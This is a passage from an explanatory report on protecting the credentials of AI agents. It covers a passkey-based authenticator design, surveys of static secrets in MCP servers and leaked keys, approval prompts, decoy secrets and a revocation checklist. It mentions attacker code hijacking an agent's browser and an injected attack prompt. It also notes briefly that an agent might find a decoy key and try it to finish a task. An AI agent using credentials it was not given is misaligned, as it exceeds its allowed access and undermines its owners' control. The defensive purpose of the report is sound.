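Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator*, published in November 2026, combines scope, lifetime and binding in one design. It adapts passkeys, which are website-specific login keys that a phone or computer usually keeps in secure hardware. A person normally has to approve every use of a passkey, so an agent can't use one unattended.

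In the proposal, a separate program called the authenticator runs outside the agent's account or sandbox and holds a key for each service. A person uses their passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval and an expiry date. When the agent tries to contact a service, the software running the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so a deceived model can't name a different one. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. If the action needs approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's device, and the approval covers only that action. The service checks all this and issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key.

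No one has built the full system. Ganesan considered how the design would have affected five real incidents and judged that it would have blocked three and contained two. Ganesan made these qualitative judgments about their own design after the incidents were known.

The paper looks generous in at least one case, where it counts the malicious Nx packages as blocked because there would have been no credentials on disk to steal. It relies on the authenticator refusing requests from programs that the agent didn't start. But if an agent had installed the package, the malicious script would have been one of the agent's own programs. The script couldn't have copied a key, but it might have used any permission in the mandate that didn't need fresh approval, so it would be fairer to call that attack contained than blocked.

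Ganesan acknowledges that the check on which program is making a request is weak on most desktop systems, that an attacker with administrator rights on the developer's machine could defeat it, and that people may tire of approving requests. The design covers APIs, Git, SSH, cloud services and package registries but includes nothing for ordinary website sessions, so the wholesale firm's accounting session would benefit only if the accounting service also had a suitable API.

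### How common static secrets are

Many agents still depend on static secrets, which stay valid until someone changes them. The best-known figures are for MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside services such as GitHub.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) used a language model to read the documentation in each of 5,205 public code repositories. It reports that 88% of the servers need credentials, 53% use static API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth, which can issue short-lived tokens with limited scope. Of the API keys, 79% reach the server through environment variables. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells credential management for AI agents.

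Later accounts, including Ganesan's, describe this as a survey of 5,205 servers, but about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages seem to describe somewhat under 4,000. The language model couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers, and static secrets account for about 86% of the rest. The survey covers the documented instructions for users, which may differ from what careful companies do.

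Developers can't always avoid long-term API keys. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many of the services people want to connect don't support OAuth, so the MCP server needs one.

The other widely quoted figures come from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) counts 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved code changes) during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, a rise of 81%. The count of secrets in MCP configuration files that Ganesan cites also comes from this report. All these figures cover only secrets in public code.

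GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that more than 64% of the leaked secrets the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when retested in January 2026. The exposure window for those secrets had already lasted at least three years, because they had neither expired nor been revoked.

GitGuardian also examined 6,943 machines compromised by Shai-Hulud 2, a malicious program that spread through software packages, and found 33,185 different secrets. About 59% of the machines were automated build machines, not personal computers. Build machines are more like an agent's sandbox because they also run other people's code unattended and with access to credentials.

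### Human approval

If a secret has no useful limits of its own, the most damaging actions can still require a person's approval. Kenney and colleagues recommend this for money transfers, deletions, publishing outside the company, permission changes, bulk exports, changes to live systems and expensive calls.

Approval prompts work best when they are rare. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove inattention, but Anthropic says users paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. Anthropic later confined Claude Code's commands to a sandbox, which cut the number of prompts by 84%.

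The firm would do better to have an employee approve payments on their own computer or phone, because attacker code that controls the browser in the virtual machine could click a confirmation button there or change what the page shows. The agent could enter the day's bills before anyone arrives, and the employee could release the payments at nine o'clock after checking the bank details against earlier invoices. The accounting service must also refuse to pay without that approval, because a rule that exists only in the agent's instructions would not stop attacker code.

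### Decoy secrets

For a secret that never expires, the exposure window depends on how soon someone notices the theft. A decoy secret can shorten that time. It looks like a real credential but gives access to nothing, and it raises an alarm when anyone tries to use it. The firm could put a decoy key in the usual place for cloud keys and store the real one elsewhere. No legitimate program would need the decoy, so any use of it would be suspicious.

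If the thief tried the decoy 30 minutes after the theft and the firm revoked all its credentials an hour later, the thief would have 90 minutes to use the cloud key instead of 73 hours.

The marker Anthropic added to the Slack thread with its attack prompt was a similar alarm. GitGuardian sells decoy credentials called honeytokens.

A decoy secret helps detect a thief only if the thief tries to use it. An attacker who works through the logged-in browser would never use it, and a careful one might recognize it as a decoy. The agent may also find the decoy and try it while looking for a way to finish a task. The resulting alert would be a false alarm about an attack, but the agent's behavior would still be worth knowing about.

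### What to revoke after an attack

Deleting the sandbox doesn't cancel copied secrets, so the wholesale firm would also have to revoke them at each service. If it finds that its agent ran attacker code, a sensible order would be:

1. Shut down the virtual machine or cut it off from the network, so that the code can't request new tokens or capture new logins.
2. From a clean computer, change the mailbox password and end all mailbox sessions, because the mailbox receives password-reset links for other services.
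3. End every session of the agent's user at the accounting service, revoke the model API key and the cloud token, including any refresh token, and remove the SSH key's public half from the archive server.
4. Look for access the attacker may have created, such as new SSH keys, new users or a rule that forwards incoming mail.
5. Start a new virtual machine from a template that predates the attack, and issue new secrets only to that one.

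Secrets that attacker code could use but not read need a different response. If the SSH key stayed in ssh-agent on the host, the attacker probably has no copy of it. The firm should stop the forwarding and check what the attacker did on the archive server, which may matter more than replacing the key. The IETF warns that an attacker who can request unlimited signatures might in theory work out a key from tiny differences in timing or power use, so a cautious firm might replace it anyway.

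With a broker, deleting the secret from the host isn't enough if a copy may have leaked, because the service still accepts the copy. A replacement secret may also take effect later than the user expects. According to Docker, if a user changes a secret that all sandboxes share, a running sandbox doesn't get the new value until the user recreates that sandbox.

People often put off replacing a secret because doing so can interrupt other work. If the invoice agent shares its cloud token with the firm's web shop, revoking the token also stops the shop, so someone may decide to wait until the evening. If only the agent uses the token, the firm can revoke it as soon as anyone is suspicious.
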